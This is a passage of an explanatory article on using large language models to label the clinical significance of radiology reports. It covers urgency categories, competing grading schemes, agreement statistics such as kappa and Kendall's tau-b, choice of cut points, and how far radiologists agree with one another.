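# Language models as judges of clinical significance in medical reports, and how reliable their labels are

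## What a clinical significance label is and how agreement is measured

A clinical significance label records how much a finding in a medical report, or an error in the report, should change the patient's care and how soon doctors should act on it. Radiologists make this judgement when they decide which results need a telephone call and which can wait for the written report. Researchers now also get these labels from large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to written instructions, because a model is cheaper and faster than an expert. Most of the research covers radiology reports, in which a radiologist interprets an X-ray, ultrasound, CT or MRI examination for the doctor who ordered it. The results may not apply to pathology reports or discharge letters.

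Here is an invented report on a chest X-ray:

> Indication: Cough and fever for three days.
>
> Findings: Patchy opacity in the right lower lobe. No pneumothorax or pleural effusion. Heart size normal. Old healed fracture of the left sixth rib.
>
> Impression: Right lower lobe pneumonia.

A labeller, human or machine, has to decide whether the report is normal, abnormal or critical. The patient has pneumonia, so the report isn't normal. Choosing between abnormal and critical is harder, and part of the answer is in the first line.

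The indication gives the reason for the examination, usually symptoms and sometimes a suspected diagnosis. The radiologist describes what the images show in the findings and draws a conclusion in the impression, with a diagnosis where possible and any advisable follow-up. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (last revised in 2025) recommends all three, though a brief report may omit the impression.

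Visser, de Vries and Kors (2020), in *Assessment of actionable findings in radiology reports*, give an example much like the invented report. If a patient has fever and cough and the X-ray confirms the pneumonia the doctor suspected, the ordinary written report is enough. If the doctor suspected a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) but the X-ray suggests pneumonia, the radiologist should contact the doctor directly so that the right treatment starts. The invented report would likewise deserve a different label if its indication were "sudden chest pain, suspected pneumothorax" and every other line stayed the same, but a labeller that receives only the impression cannot tell the two cases apart.

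### Presence and significance

Older labelling software had the easier task of detecting whether a finding is present. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as extracting the presence of clinically important observations from a report. It labels each of 13 observations, such as pneumonia or fracture, as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, and has a separate label for reports with no finding. In the invented report, this scheme labels pneumonia and fracture positive and pneumothorax negative. The fracture label is correct, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to make an urgent call, because it doesn't show that the rib healed long ago.

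A significance label also requires a judgement about whether the finding is new, whether anyone expected it and what happens if nobody acts. American radiologists have a shared scheme for that judgement. *Actionable findings and the role of IT support* (Larson, Berland and colleagues, 2014) describes how an American College of Radiology group sorted "actionable findings" by how soon they should be communicated. These are findings that the radiologist should communicate outside the usual channels because they are urgent or unexpected. The examples below come from Visser and colleagues and from *Communication of Actionable Information* (Boland, Duszak and Larson, 2014).

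| Category | Communication within | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minutes | Bleeding inside the skull; tension pneumothorax |
| 2 | Hours | Pneumothorax; appendicitis; unexpected bowel obstruction |
| 3 | Days | Suspected cancer without acute danger; cirrhosis |

Pneumothorax appears twice in the scheme because a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure on the heart and lungs, can kill quickly, while other cases leave a few hours to act. The scheme applies only to findings that are new or have clearly worsened, so a severe but stable condition that the doctors already know about may need no special communication.

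Larson and colleagues did not believe definitive lists were possible, and they expected hospitals to adapt theirs to local needs. In the same year, Boland and colleagues complained that a surprising number of radiology departments still had no policy on what counts as a critical finding.

The College's current practice parameter instead describes three situations that may justify faster or more direct communication. The first is a finding that suggests a need for immediate or urgent intervention, such as a pneumothorax or a badly misplaced tube. The second is a conflict between the radiologist's reading and an earlier reading of the same examination, where failure to act could harm the patient. The third is a significant and unexpected finding that can wait for now but would probably lead to a bad outcome if nobody followed it up. The scheme of minutes, hours and days has no category for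 conflicting readings, and a labeller can recognise such a conflict only if the report mentions the earlier reading. The College adds that its parameters are not inflexible rules and leaves the final judgement to the practitioner.

### Why "abnormal" and "critical" are different classes

Visser and colleagues applied the three categories to 1,000 randomly selected reports from a large Dutch university hospital. Two radiologists labelled every report and resolved their disagreements in a meeting. They put 23 reports in category 1, 131 in category 2 and 171 in category 3, and found nothing actionable in the other 675. The share of critical reports is 2.3% if "critical" means only category 1, 15.4% if it includes category 2, and 32.5% if it includes all three. Usage in the field does vary this much. For example, *Automated Detection of Cancer-Suspicious Findings in Japanese Radiology Reports*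 classes cancers as critical though not urgent, which would make a good part of category 3 critical.

The remaining 675 reports were not all normal. The radiologists left out stable findings, as the scheme directs, so a report on a known, unchanged tumour is grouped with reports on healthy chests. One of the radiologists reviewed the 325 actionable reports again, asking whether each finding was still actionable given the patient's clinical situation, and removed 230 reports, including 3 of the 23 in category 1.

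A normal finding can also be critical. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a system for grading AI-written radiology reports, records each finding's status (normal or abnormal) separately from its significance (critical, urgent, notable or routine). When a doctor orders a scan to look for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, the sentence "no pulmonary embolism" describes a healthy state but also answers the doctor's question, so *RadMatch* treats omitting or reversing it as a critical error. A single scale from normal through abnormal to critical combines status and significance, so some reports will not fit it.

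### From word lists to LLM judges

Early labelling software followed rules. The program behind *CheXpert* (2019), a large public collection of chest X-rays, looked for words that name a condition and then applied rules for negation and uncertainty. One of these rules keeps "cannot exclude pneumothorax" from counting as a denial. Later classifiers learned from examples. Smit and colleagues trained theirs on the rule-based program's output and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled. *Automatic detection of actionable radiology reports using bidirectional encoder representations from transformers* (Nakamura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier trained to identify actionable reports. Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* that, until recently, each new use required custom training of this kind.

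A general-purpose language model removes that step. Its developers train it on broad text rather than for one medical task, and the user directs it with written instructions, called a prompt. Dorfner, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Open-Source There Yet?*, gave GPT-4 and several freely available models a short task description, an answer template and a chest X-ray report, and received labels for whether each finding was present. To get a significance label instead, the user changes the question, and its wording then matters a good deal.

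An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to label or grade a text in place of a human rater. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates two roles. As an annotator, the model labels texts for later analysis or training. As an evaluator, it assesses the output of another system, so an unreliable judge leads directly to wrong conclusions about that system. Medical researchers use models in both roles. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three formats of judgement: a score on each criterion, a choice between two texts, and a pass-or-fail check for a defined fault. Asking whether a report is critical resembles the pass-or-fail check, and the categories of minutes, hours and days resemble scores on a criterion.

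### Four uses of the labels

The oldest use of these labels is alerting clinicians. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* cites a study by Ignácio and colleagues in which only 55.7% of clinicians read the whole report thoroughly. *Evaluating the Role of GPT-4 and GPT-4o* tested whether the two models could pick out chest X-ray reports that need further assessment. The College's working group thought software could help most with less urgent findings, such as cancers, where the danger is that a message gets lost over weeks. It preferred a telephone call for bleeding in the skull.

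Researchers also use the labels to select training data and other research material. *More performant and scalable* (2025) uses LLMs to mark each of 18 conditions as present or absent in a report, then uses the labels to train a model that interprets the images. *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* (2026) charts the normal size of the brain's fluid-filled chambers, which requires scans of people without relevant disease. The researchers used a German-language model to screen 9,622 reports with yes-or-no questions about five kinds of abnormality, and it flagged no significant finding in 5,805. If the model misses an abnormal report, a diseased brain can end up in the reference group.

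The third use is testing other AI systems. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* (2025) tests ChestEye, a commercial product that interprets chest X-rays. The researchers took the correct answers from radiologists' reports with the help of LLMs and text-matching rules. Labels that serve as the correct answers in a test are called its reference standard, and the product's score depends on them as well as on the product. In *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2026) used LLM-made diagnostic labels to both train and test models that interpret brain scans, and had neuroradiologists verify a subset of the labels.

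The same team also used a judge in the fourth way, to score AI-written reports. Several models wrote findings from brain scans. GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted each set of findings as unremarkable, routine or urgent, and the researchers compared the results with the correct level of urgency for each scan. Corbière and colleagues' system splits the AI-written report and a radiologist's report into single findings, pairs them up, and counts the mismatches that rank above routine. Their significance label describes how serious an error is, even if the patient may be healthy.

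### Measuring agreement

Suppose radiologists have labelled 100 reports as critical or not critical, and a model labels the same reports. The radiologists' labels serve as the reference standard. The numbers are invented.

| | Radiologists: critical | Radiologists: not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: critical | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Model: not critical | 2 | 84 | 86 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

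Prevalence is the share of all reports that are truly critical, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of truly critical reports that the model labels critical, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-critical reports that the model labels non-critical, here 84 of 90, or 93%. Precision is the share of the model's critical labels that are right, here 8 of 14, or 57%. A clinician who receives these alerts would find that 6 of 14 were false, even though specificity is 93%. Some papers combine precision and sensitivity into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 here.

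Precision depends heavily on prevalence. In the Dutch sample, 2.3% of reports were critical (category 1). With the same sensitivity and specificity, a model labeling 1,000 reports at that prevalence would catch about 18 of the 23 critical reports and wrongly flag about 65 of the other 977, so only 22% of its alerts would be right. Precision measured in an emergency department, where urgent findings are common, is therefore a poor guide to precision among routine outpatients.

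Accuracy, the plain share of matching labels, is 92% in the table. A program that labelled every report "not critical" would score 90% and catch nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the two raters' label frequencies would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The radiologists label 10% of reports critical and the model 14%. By chance they would both choose "critical" for 0.10 × 0.14 = 1.4% of reports and both choose "not critical" for 0.90 × 0.86 = 77.4%, a total of 78.8%. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788), or 0.62. Kappa is 0 for the program that never flags anything and 1 for perfect agreement. On a widely used scale from Landis and Koch, values above 0.6 count as "substantial" and values above 0.8 as "almost perfect", but kappa tends to fall when one class is rare.

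For graded labels, researchers often weight kappa so that a two-level disagreement counts more than a one-level disagreement. Pakull and colleagues use a related coefficient, Gwet's, which estimates chance agreement differently. They also warn that chance-corrected figures are not comparable between tasks of different difficulty, so they compare each judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another on the same items. For example, a kappa of 0.62 is weak if two radiologists reach 0.9 on the same reports, but about as good as can be expected if they reach 0.6.

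Kendall's tau-b measures whether two raters put cases in the same order. Take every possible pair of cases. A pair is concordant if both raters place the same case higher and discordant if they place different cases higher. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs, T₁ pairs that only the first rater ties and T₂ pairs that only the second rater ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

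Tau-b ranges from 1, when two sets of ratings put the reports in the same order, to −1, when the orders are reversed. Corbière and colleagues use it to compare their system's error counts with radiologists' judgements, since a score can rank reports correctly without matching anyone's count. Because tau-b compares only order, it can miss a consistent bias. Suppose a radiologist rates three reports routine, notable and urgent, and a model rates them notable, urgent and critical. Tau-b is 1, but the two disagree on every label. If a rating of urgent or higher triggers an alert, the radiologist's ratings would trigger one alert and the model's two.

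## How a model is prompted to label reports, and how its answers become two classes

A rank correlation such as tau-b doesn't require a cut point, but a hospital needs one to send alerts, and a researcher needs one to separate normal reports from critical ones. The earlier choices are which unit of text the model labels, how the prompt defines significance, what the prompt reveals about the patient, and what form the answer takes. Any of these can change a report's label even if the report's wording stays the same.

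### What goes into the prompt

A prompt can ask about a whole report, an organ, a finding or an error. One question about the whole report takes the least computation, but a one-word answer doesn't show which sentence led to it. The system in *LEAVS* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) works through abdominal CT reports organ by organ. For each of nine organs, the model lists the sentences about that organ, then checks the leftover sentences one at a time. Next, it answers a multiple-choice question about the types of finding in those sentences, such as an enlarged organ, a measurable lesion or a change after surgery. For each type present, it rates how certain the report's wording is and how urgent the finding is.

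Corbière and colleagues use the single finding as their unit, meaning the smallest statement that could have a clinical consequence of its own. Their RadMatch system splits "No pneumothorax or pleural effusion" into two findings and merges repeated mentions of the same observation. If the findings section and the impression differ in certainty, it keeps the impression's wording, because clinicians act on the impression. When a model judges an AI-written report, the unit is usually an error.

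The prompt also has to define significance, because otherwise nobody can tell which standard the model applied. RadMatch's prompt gives definitions, examples and size limits. It classes a lung nodule under 6 mm on CT as routine and one of 6 mm or more as notable, meaning that it needs follow-up. On a plain X-ray, it classes every nodule as notable. Under this prompt, the model must answer "abnormal" if it can't decide whether a finding is normal, and "routine" if it can't decide how significant the finding is.

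Patient context can change the answer as much as the definition does. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), a system for scoring AI-written chest X-ray reports, gives the model the patient's age and the indication when available. Calcium in the aorta then counts as expected in a 75-year-old but may call for action in a 25-year-old. RadMatch also uses the indication, but its list classes uncomplicated aortic atherosclerosis as routine, with exceptions only for acute disease and for findings the exam was ordered to investigate.

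More context can make labels less accurate. Park, Windsor and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Spinal MRI Labelling from Reports Using a Large Language Model*, removed the clinical history from cancer reports before labelling them. The history often mentioned a cancer elsewhere in the body, or the doctor's query "?cancer", and either could lead the model to report a spinal tumour that the scan didn't show. They wanted labels that matched the images, but a label for clinical significance usually needs the history.

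Some prompts include worked examples. RadMatch takes its examples from reports that board-certified radiologists reviewed, and it can be adapted to another body region with a few new ones. LEAVS uses no worked examples and relies on its definitions. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o no labelled reports but listed hedging words such as "possibly" and "suspected", with translations because the reports were in German.

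A prompt can also ask the model to reason before it answers. In most of its steps, LEAVS tells the model to think step by step and explain the medical meaning of each sentence. A second prompt then asks for a short summary of the answer that a program can read. Labelling a report took about 17 minutes with the reasoning and 1.4 minutes without it on two high-end graphics processors, and the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Park and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, in which the model first summarises the report with one condition in mind and then answers yes or no.

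The last part of the prompt specifies the output format. *GreenRFM* (2026) asks for 30 comma-separated values on one line, one for each finding in a fixed order. This format is compact, but if the model drops one value, every later label moves to the wrong finding. Kreutzer and colleagues avoided this problem with a template in JSON, a text format in which every value has a name, so each "true" appears next to the condition it describes.

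The program that reads the model's answers also needs checks. RadMatch rejects and repeats any matching step that leaves a finding unaccounted for. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) shows errors that can occur without such checks. In the chest X-ray benchmark that Kozłowski audited and withdrew, the program passed only the first 4,000 characters of five AI-written reports to the labelling model and logged two empty files as successful outputs. Cutting off the end of a report is a particular risk for significance labels because the impression usually comes last.

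### Three schemes for grading significance

LEAVS, CRIMSON and RadMatch use four levels. Two of them draw on the American College of Radiology's urgency categories of minutes, hours and days. LEAVS adds a fourth level for findings that need no action.

| | LEAVS | CRIMSON | RadMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Labelling abdominal CT reports | Scoring AI-written chest X-ray reports | Scoring AI-written radiology reports |
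| Highest level | High: needs immediate treatment | Urgent (weight 1): life-threatening or needs immediate intervention | Critical: life-threatening, communicate within minutes |
| Next level | Medium: needs treatment | Actionable, not urgent (0.5): changes management | Urgent: needs attention within hours to days |
| Next level | Low: could cause problems later | Not actionable (0.25): little impact but worth recording | Notable: needs follow-up, work-up or treatment |
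| Lowest level | Normal, expected or chronic | Expected or benign (0): no effect on care | Routine: needs no follow-up, work-up or treatment |
| Normal findings | Receive no level | Left out | Receive a level that depends on the clinical question |

The levels mean different things in different schemes. CRIMSON gives consolidation, the dense shadow typical of pneumonia, as an example of an actionable finding that is not urgent, while RadMatch lists pneumonia with consolidation as urgent. If a researcher counts "urgent" and above as positive, a patient with ordinary pneumonia is positive under RadMatch and negative under CRIMSON. Readers therefore need a paper's definition of "urgent" to interpret the term.

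The schemes also differ in what they do with the levels. LEAVS only puts findings in order. CRIMSON turns the levels into numbers, and its score for an AI-written report is:

score = (credit for correct findings − weight of invented findings) / weight of all findings in the radiologist's report

Each finding that appears in both reports adds its weight to the score, less a deduction for significant errors of detail such as naming the wrong lung. Suppose the radiologist reports a nodule (weight 0.5) and a minor finding (weight 0.25). A draft that mentions only the minor finding scores 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, and one that mentions only the nodule scores 0.67. A draft that mentions both but also invents a tension pneumothorax (weight 1) gets a negative score, which a further formula adjusts to −0.2. This is lower than the score of 0 for a draft that calls everything normal.

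A clinician might dispute the relative weights. Four invented findings of the least serious kind that is penalized, such as an extra rib in the neck, add the same penalty as one invented tension pneumothorax. RadMatch counts errors instead of weighting them, but its main count treats every error above routine alike, so missing a 7 mm gallbladder polyp and missing a torn aorta each add one. Corbière and colleagues therefore also report figures for critical and urgent findings alone.

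A fourth definition is based on the reader's overall impression of the scan instead of on treatment. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt for NeuroJudge, which compares two AI-written brain scan reports with a radiologist's and picks the better one or declares a tie. The prompt defines a finding as clinically significant if it would materially alter a neuroradiologist's impression of the scan, for example how acute, severe or extensive the disease is. A minor finding leaves that impression essentially the same. The prompt lists minor findings that the judge should almost always ignore, including mild age-related shrinkage of the brain and limited sinus disease. A large, old stroke would count as significant under this definition because it changes a neuroradiologist's impression of the scan, even though nobody may need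 to act on it. Under LEAVS's definitions, the same stroke would belong at the lowest level as a chronic finding.

NeuroJudge returns a short rationale and then its verdict. A language model writes its output from start to finish, so a rationale placed after the verdict could not influence it.

The definitions differ most on normal findings. RadMatch treats the omission of "no pulmonary embolism" as a critical error if the doctor asked about an embolism. CRIMSON doesn't penalise it, because Baharoon and colleagues exclude normal findings, which radiologists include or omit as a matter of style. NeuroJudge, which covers brain scans, follows the same policy for an omitted "no hemorrhage". This policy keeps good reports from losing points over style, but it also misses omissions that leave the doctor's question unanswered.

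### Combining findings into one label

A system that labels individual findings still needs a rule for combining those labels into one for the whole report. LEAVS takes the highest urgency in each organ, and a researcher could extend that rule to the whole report. The most common rule for presence labels is that any positive finding makes the report positive. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) applies this rule to 14 conditions on chest X-rays and marks a report as diseased if any condition is definite or uncertain. It also has a strict normal label, which requires an explicit phrase of normality and no definite or uncertain disease. A report that describes a clear chest without using one of the expected phrases is neither diseased nor strictly normal, so the size of the normal group depends on which label the researcher uses to define it.

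The any-positive rule also accumulates mistakes, because one false positive is enough to make the whole report positive. If a labeller wrongly marks 1% of absent findings as present, and its mistakes are independent, a normal report with 26 labels has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Kreutzer and colleagues found that GPT-4o got 98.6% of the labels right in elbow X-ray reports from their own hospital, but got all 29 labels right in only 74.4% of the reports. Independent mistakes would have left about 66% of reports fully correct, so the errors cluster somewhat in difficult reports. Labelling a report by its highest urgency level has the same weakness, because one finding rated too urgent can set the label for the whole report.

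### Moving the cut point

This invented report shows what happens when four levels become two classes:

> Indication: Persistent cough.
>
> Findings (chest CT): Small left pleural effusion, unchanged. New 7 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe. No pneumothorax.

By RadMatch's definitions, the effusion (fluid around the lung) is notable because it is more than a trace, and the nodule is notable because it exceeds 6 mm. "No pneumothorax" is routine because a cough doesn't raise suspicion of one. RadMatch grades individual findings, not whole reports, so the example uses the highest level among the findings as the report's level. The table shows the report's class at three cut points, first for a patient with a cough and then for a patient with the same findings who fell off a ladder.

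| A report is positive if its highest finding is | Persistent cough | Fall from a ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Notable or above | Positive | Positive |
| Urgent or above | Negative | Positive |
| Critical | Negative | Positive |

For the patient with a cough, the label changes between the first cut point and the second. RadMatch uses both. Its main error count includes everything from notable upwards, while its stricter triage figures start at urgent. Both are reasonable, because a clinic that tracks follow-up scans needs to catch the nodule, while an on-call radiologist would not want a phone alert for it.

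The fall changes the class at two of the three cut points, although the findings are the same. RadMatch's prompt raises "no pneumothorax" to critical after trauma because the doctor needs that answer at once. This makes sense for grading errors, since an AI-written report that got the sentence wrong could be dangerous. But an alerting system that used the same rule would send an urgent message that the patient has no pneumothorax. An alerting system that borrows these levels should take the highest level among abnormal findings only, which would make the two columns of the table identical.

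*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) merges critical and significant errors into one "clinically significant" class, partly because the boundary between them can be subjective and depend on context. The boundary between significant and insignificant errors remains, and it is no easier to draw for a 7 mm nodule.

### Known and expected findings

If the nodule in the example measured 5 mm instead of 7, it would be routine, but the unchanged effusion, which the doctors already knew about, would still make the report positive at the lowest cut point. The American College of Radiology's scheme leaves out known, unchanged findings, and LEAVS puts them at the bottom of its scale. RadMatch allows chronic or long-stable findings, and expected after-effects of a procedure, to be rated notable but no higher.

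RadMatch also rates a surgically removed organ as notable, however long ago the operation was. This helps catch AI-written reports that describe a gallbladder the patient no longer has. But a researcher who used "nothing above routine" to select healthy people would exclude everyone who has had their gallbladder removed. CRIMSON gives expected and benign findings a weight of zero, on the grounds that radiologists vary widely in whether they mention them.

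### Uncertain wording

Radiologists often hedge, with phrases such as "possible fracture" or "cannot exclude early pneumonia". *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) lists the usual ways of handling the resulting uncertain labels when training a model. Researchers can ignore them, count them all as positive or all as negative, keep them as a separate class, or train a model on the clear cases and use it to relabel the rest.

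Two papers that start from the same kind of chest X-ray labels treat uncertain findings in opposite ways. Irany and Akwafuo (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning of GPT Architectures for Parameter-Efficient Clinical Text Classification*, put reports with positive or uncertain findings into one class, because they regard uncertain findings as clinically relevant. That class holds 16,501 of their 50,000 reports, or 33%. Song, Subramanyam and colleagues (2024), in *LaB-RAG*, labelled positive findings 1 and negative, uncertain and unmentioned findings 0. A report whose only abnormal statement is "cannot exclude early pneumonia" would be grouped with the positive reports in the first paper, but would get the same pneumonia label as a healthy person's report in the second. Neither paper used a general-purpose language model to make these labels, but anyone who prompts one for a yes-or-no answer faces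 the same decision, and may leave it to the model without noticing.

Methods also differ in how they treat findings that a report doesn't mention. GreenRFM's prompt assigns −1 if the report is ambiguous, uncertain or lacks information, so "possible appendicitis" gets the same value as a report that never mentions the appendix. *CLEAR* (2025) points out that radiologists often don't state negative findings, so an unmentioned finding is frequently absent, and RadMatch treats it as absent. *CLEAR* also observes that cautious radiologists hedge even when the evidence suggests a finding is likely, so an "uncertain" label partly reflects who wrote the report.

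Finer scales keep more information than two classes do. For *CLEAR*, radiologists chose among five degrees of certainty, from confidently present to confidently absent, and the researchers then merged "likely" with "confidently" on each side, which left three classes of positive, unclear and negative. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, ranked common hedging phrases with the help of language models, had experts validate the ranking, and used it to give each finding a probability. With probabilities, a researcher can choose the cut point later and use a low one for alerts and a higher one for training data.

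There is some evidence that it makes little difference whether uncertain labels are changed to "present" or "absent". Kreutzer and colleagues trained two sets of models to read X-rays, one with each version of the labels. They compared the models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For elbows, both versions averaged 0.80, and no difference in the study was statistically significant.

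This result doesn't transfer easily to significance labels. The elbow training and validation data contained only 492 uncertain labels out of roughly 87,000, so switching them could hardly have mattered. GPT-4o also missed much of the hedging. It found uncertain labels in 48 of 745 elbow test reports, while a human checker found them in 78. AUC, like tau-b, doesn't depend on a cut point, but with one fixed cut point the two versions sometimes differed. For displaced collarbone fractures at the outside hospital, sensitivity was 80% in one version and 70% in the other, and specificity changed in the opposite direction.

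The better mapping may also depend on the question. *Automated Extraction of Unstructured Post-SBRT Toxicity Data from Radiology Reports* (2026) used a language model to look for side effects and cancer progression after precisely aimed radiotherapy. Counting "maybe" as "yes" improved the model's performance on distant progression, the spread of the cancer to other parts of the body. The paper reports this benefit only for that outcome, so the same mapping might not suit others.

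### Adjustable labels from "yes" and "no"

A model that answers with a bare "yes" has already applied a cut point that the user can't see or move. Park and colleagues found a way around this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a score before choosing one. They instructed the model to answer only "yes" or "no" and then read the scores of those two tokens, s_yes and s_no, which they converted to a number between 0 and 1:

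p = e^(s_yes) / (e^(s_yes) + e^(s_no))

If the scores are 2 and 1, p is 0.73, so the report is positive with a cut point of 0.5 and negative with one of 0.8. The researcher can try both without running the model again. These scores allow nearly as many cut points as there are reports, compared with three for a four-level scale.

Park and colleagues set their cut points on a calibration set, a separate group of reports that people had labelled by hand. They chose the value at which the share of positive reports missed equals the share of negative reports wrongly flagged. Equal shares produce similar numbers of each error only when the two classes are about the same size, as in their calibration set for spinal cancer, where 67 of 140 reports were positive. Where critical reports are as rare as in the Dutch sample, a 5% rate for both errors would mean about 42 false alarms for every critical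 report missed. A hospital should decide deliberately whether to accept that ratio.

The method requires access to the model's token scores, which not every commercial service provides. For GPT-4, Park and colleagues give only results based on yes-or-no labels. A p of 0.73 also doesn't mean that 73% of such reports are truly positive unless a calibration set confirms it. Park and colleagues studied only whether reports showed the presence of five spinal conditions. The same procedure would work for the question "Is this report critical?", but the people who label the calibration set would first have to agree on what critical means.

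### Leaving out the middle

A researcher can avoid choosing a cut point by discarding every report between the extremes and asking the model to separate normal reports from critical ones. This would exclude the invented CT report, since nearly everyone would agree that it is neither normal nor critical. The labels become cleaner and the test much easier.

The Dutch sample can illustrate how much easier classification is when the middle group is left out. Here its 23 category 1 reports count as critical, the 302 in categories 2 and 3 as the middle group, and the other 675 have nothing actionable. Suppose a model flags 21 of the critical reports, 20% of the middle group and 1% of the rest. These rates are invented, but the pattern is plausible, because a new cancer or a small pneumothorax looks more like an emergency than a clear chest does.

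| | Middle left out | All 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical reports flagged | 21 of 23 | 21 of 23 |
| Other reports flagged | 7 of 675 | 67 of 977 |
| Specificity | 99% | 93% |
| Precision | 75% | 24% |

Three in four of the model's alerts are correct in the test, but only one in four is correct in use. In a real hospital, the same model also has to label the 302 reports, and most of its false alarms are among them.

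Researchers can remove hard cases without intending to. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had three people label each report and scored each person only on cases where the other two agreed. For a fair comparison, they also scored LEAVS on those cases. Its F1 score for the presence of findings was 0.89 on the full set and averaged 0.92 on the agreed cases, which they describe as easier. The gap is small, but people are likely to disagree on more cases when they judge how much a finding matters than when they judge whether it is present.

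Kreutzer and colleagues allowed no uncertain labels in their test sets, but instead of deleting uncertain findings, they checked later scans of the same patients to see whether each finding had been real. Later scans can show whether a fracture was there, but not whether a 7 mm nodule deserved a telephone call. For significance labels, the practical alternative is to keep the middling reports in the test and give results for each level of significance separately, so that readers can see how many middling reports the model labels critical.

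## How far radiologists agree with one another on what matters

A test that includes borderline reports needs a correct label for each one, but radiologists often disagree on these labels. Their level of agreement is the standard for judging a model's score, and it depends on the question asked, the radiologists and the statistic used.

### Planted errors in CT reports

The most direct evidence on clinical significance comes from MetricEval-BodyCT, a dataset that Corbière and colleagues built to test systems that grade AI-written reports. They started with 100 reports written by radiologists, half on chest CT and half on CT of the abdomen and pelvis. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote three versions of each report, with up to seven planted errors in each. Of the 300 versions, 16 had no planted errors, 84 had one or two, 100 had three or four, and 100 had five to seven. The researchers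 meant every planted error to be clinically significant.

Two of four board-certified radiologists read each version against the original report, without knowing which errors the model had planted. They logged each error's type and whether it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. In 32 reads of the clean versions, they logged only 3 false alarms and rated none of them significant. Over all 600 reads, they logged 1,582 errors, counting an error twice if both readers noticed it, and rated 29% of them significant.

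Invented findings explain much of the gap between the errors' intended significance and the radiologists' ratings. They accounted for 57% of the logged errors, and the radiologists rated 71% of them insignificant, often because the added finding was benign. Errors in chest reports were also more often significant (35%) than those in abdominal reports (24%). A researcher who plants "significant" errors to test an LLM judge therefore needs radiologists to confirm that they are significant.

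Corbière and colleagues then compared the two readers' error counts for each version. The readers largely agreed on how many errors a report contained, but agreed much less on how many were significant. Kendall's tau-b was 0.69 for all errors (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.74) and 0.40 for significant errors (0.31 to 0.49). Leaving ties aside, this means the readers put about 85% of pairs of reports in the same order when counting all errors and about 70% when counting significant ones, where guessing would give 50%.

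Some of that drop may be statistical. An average read contained 2.6 errors but fewer than 0.8 significant ones, so a single differing judgement can easily change which of two reports has more significant errors. The figure also compares only counts, so two readers who each mark one error as significant will match even if they chose different errors.

Agreement was higher on RadPref, for which three cardiothoracic radiologists marked errors in two AI-written versions of each of 100 chest X-ray reports. Average tau-b between pairs of radiologists was 0.89 for all errors but only 0.77 for significant ones. The two versions came from different models, and large differences in quality between them would make it easier to agree on how to rank them.

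### Sorting reports into normal and abnormal

Radiologists can agree closely if they first spend months deciding what counts as abnormal. A group at King's College London did this for reports on brain MRI scans. In *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2025), two neuroradiologists, each with at least 15 years' experience, independently labelled about 3,000 reports as normal or abnormal. They agreed on 94.9%, and a third neuroradiologist settled the rest.

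An expert panel had refined the criteria in five rounds. Small vessel disease, the gradual damage that narrowed small arteries do to the brain, counts as abnormal from grade II of the Fazekas scale, so mild damage is normal. Shrinkage of the brain is abnormal only if it exceeds what is usual for the patient's age. Without such rules, two careful readers could reasonably label the same report differently.

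Agreement also depended on the kind of abnormality. *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets* (Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the project, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 for normal versus abnormal at one hospital and 0.89 at another. Fleiss' kappa can handle more than two raters. For individual categories, it ranged from 0.79 for shrinkage, where the reader has to allow for age, to 0.94 for white matter inflammation.

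These figures show what specialists can achieve after long preparation. The project also trained a physician with ten years' experience in neurology and stroke medicine to apply the same criteria, over six months. *Automated Labelling using an Attention model for Radiology reports of MRI scans* (Wood, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports that the physician's specificity was 98.9% but sensitivity only 77.2%, so almost one abnormal report in four was labelled normal. A prompt with a one-line definition of "abnormal" gives a model far less guidance than this physician had. Separating normal from abnormal reports is also easier than finding critical ones, because 38% of the main hospital's reports were abnormal, whereas critical reports are rare.

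### Why rare classes lower kappa

Agreement is harder to measure when critical findings are rare. Suppose two readers label 100 reports as critical or not critical and agree on 96 of them. The table gives three hypothetical ways this could happen.

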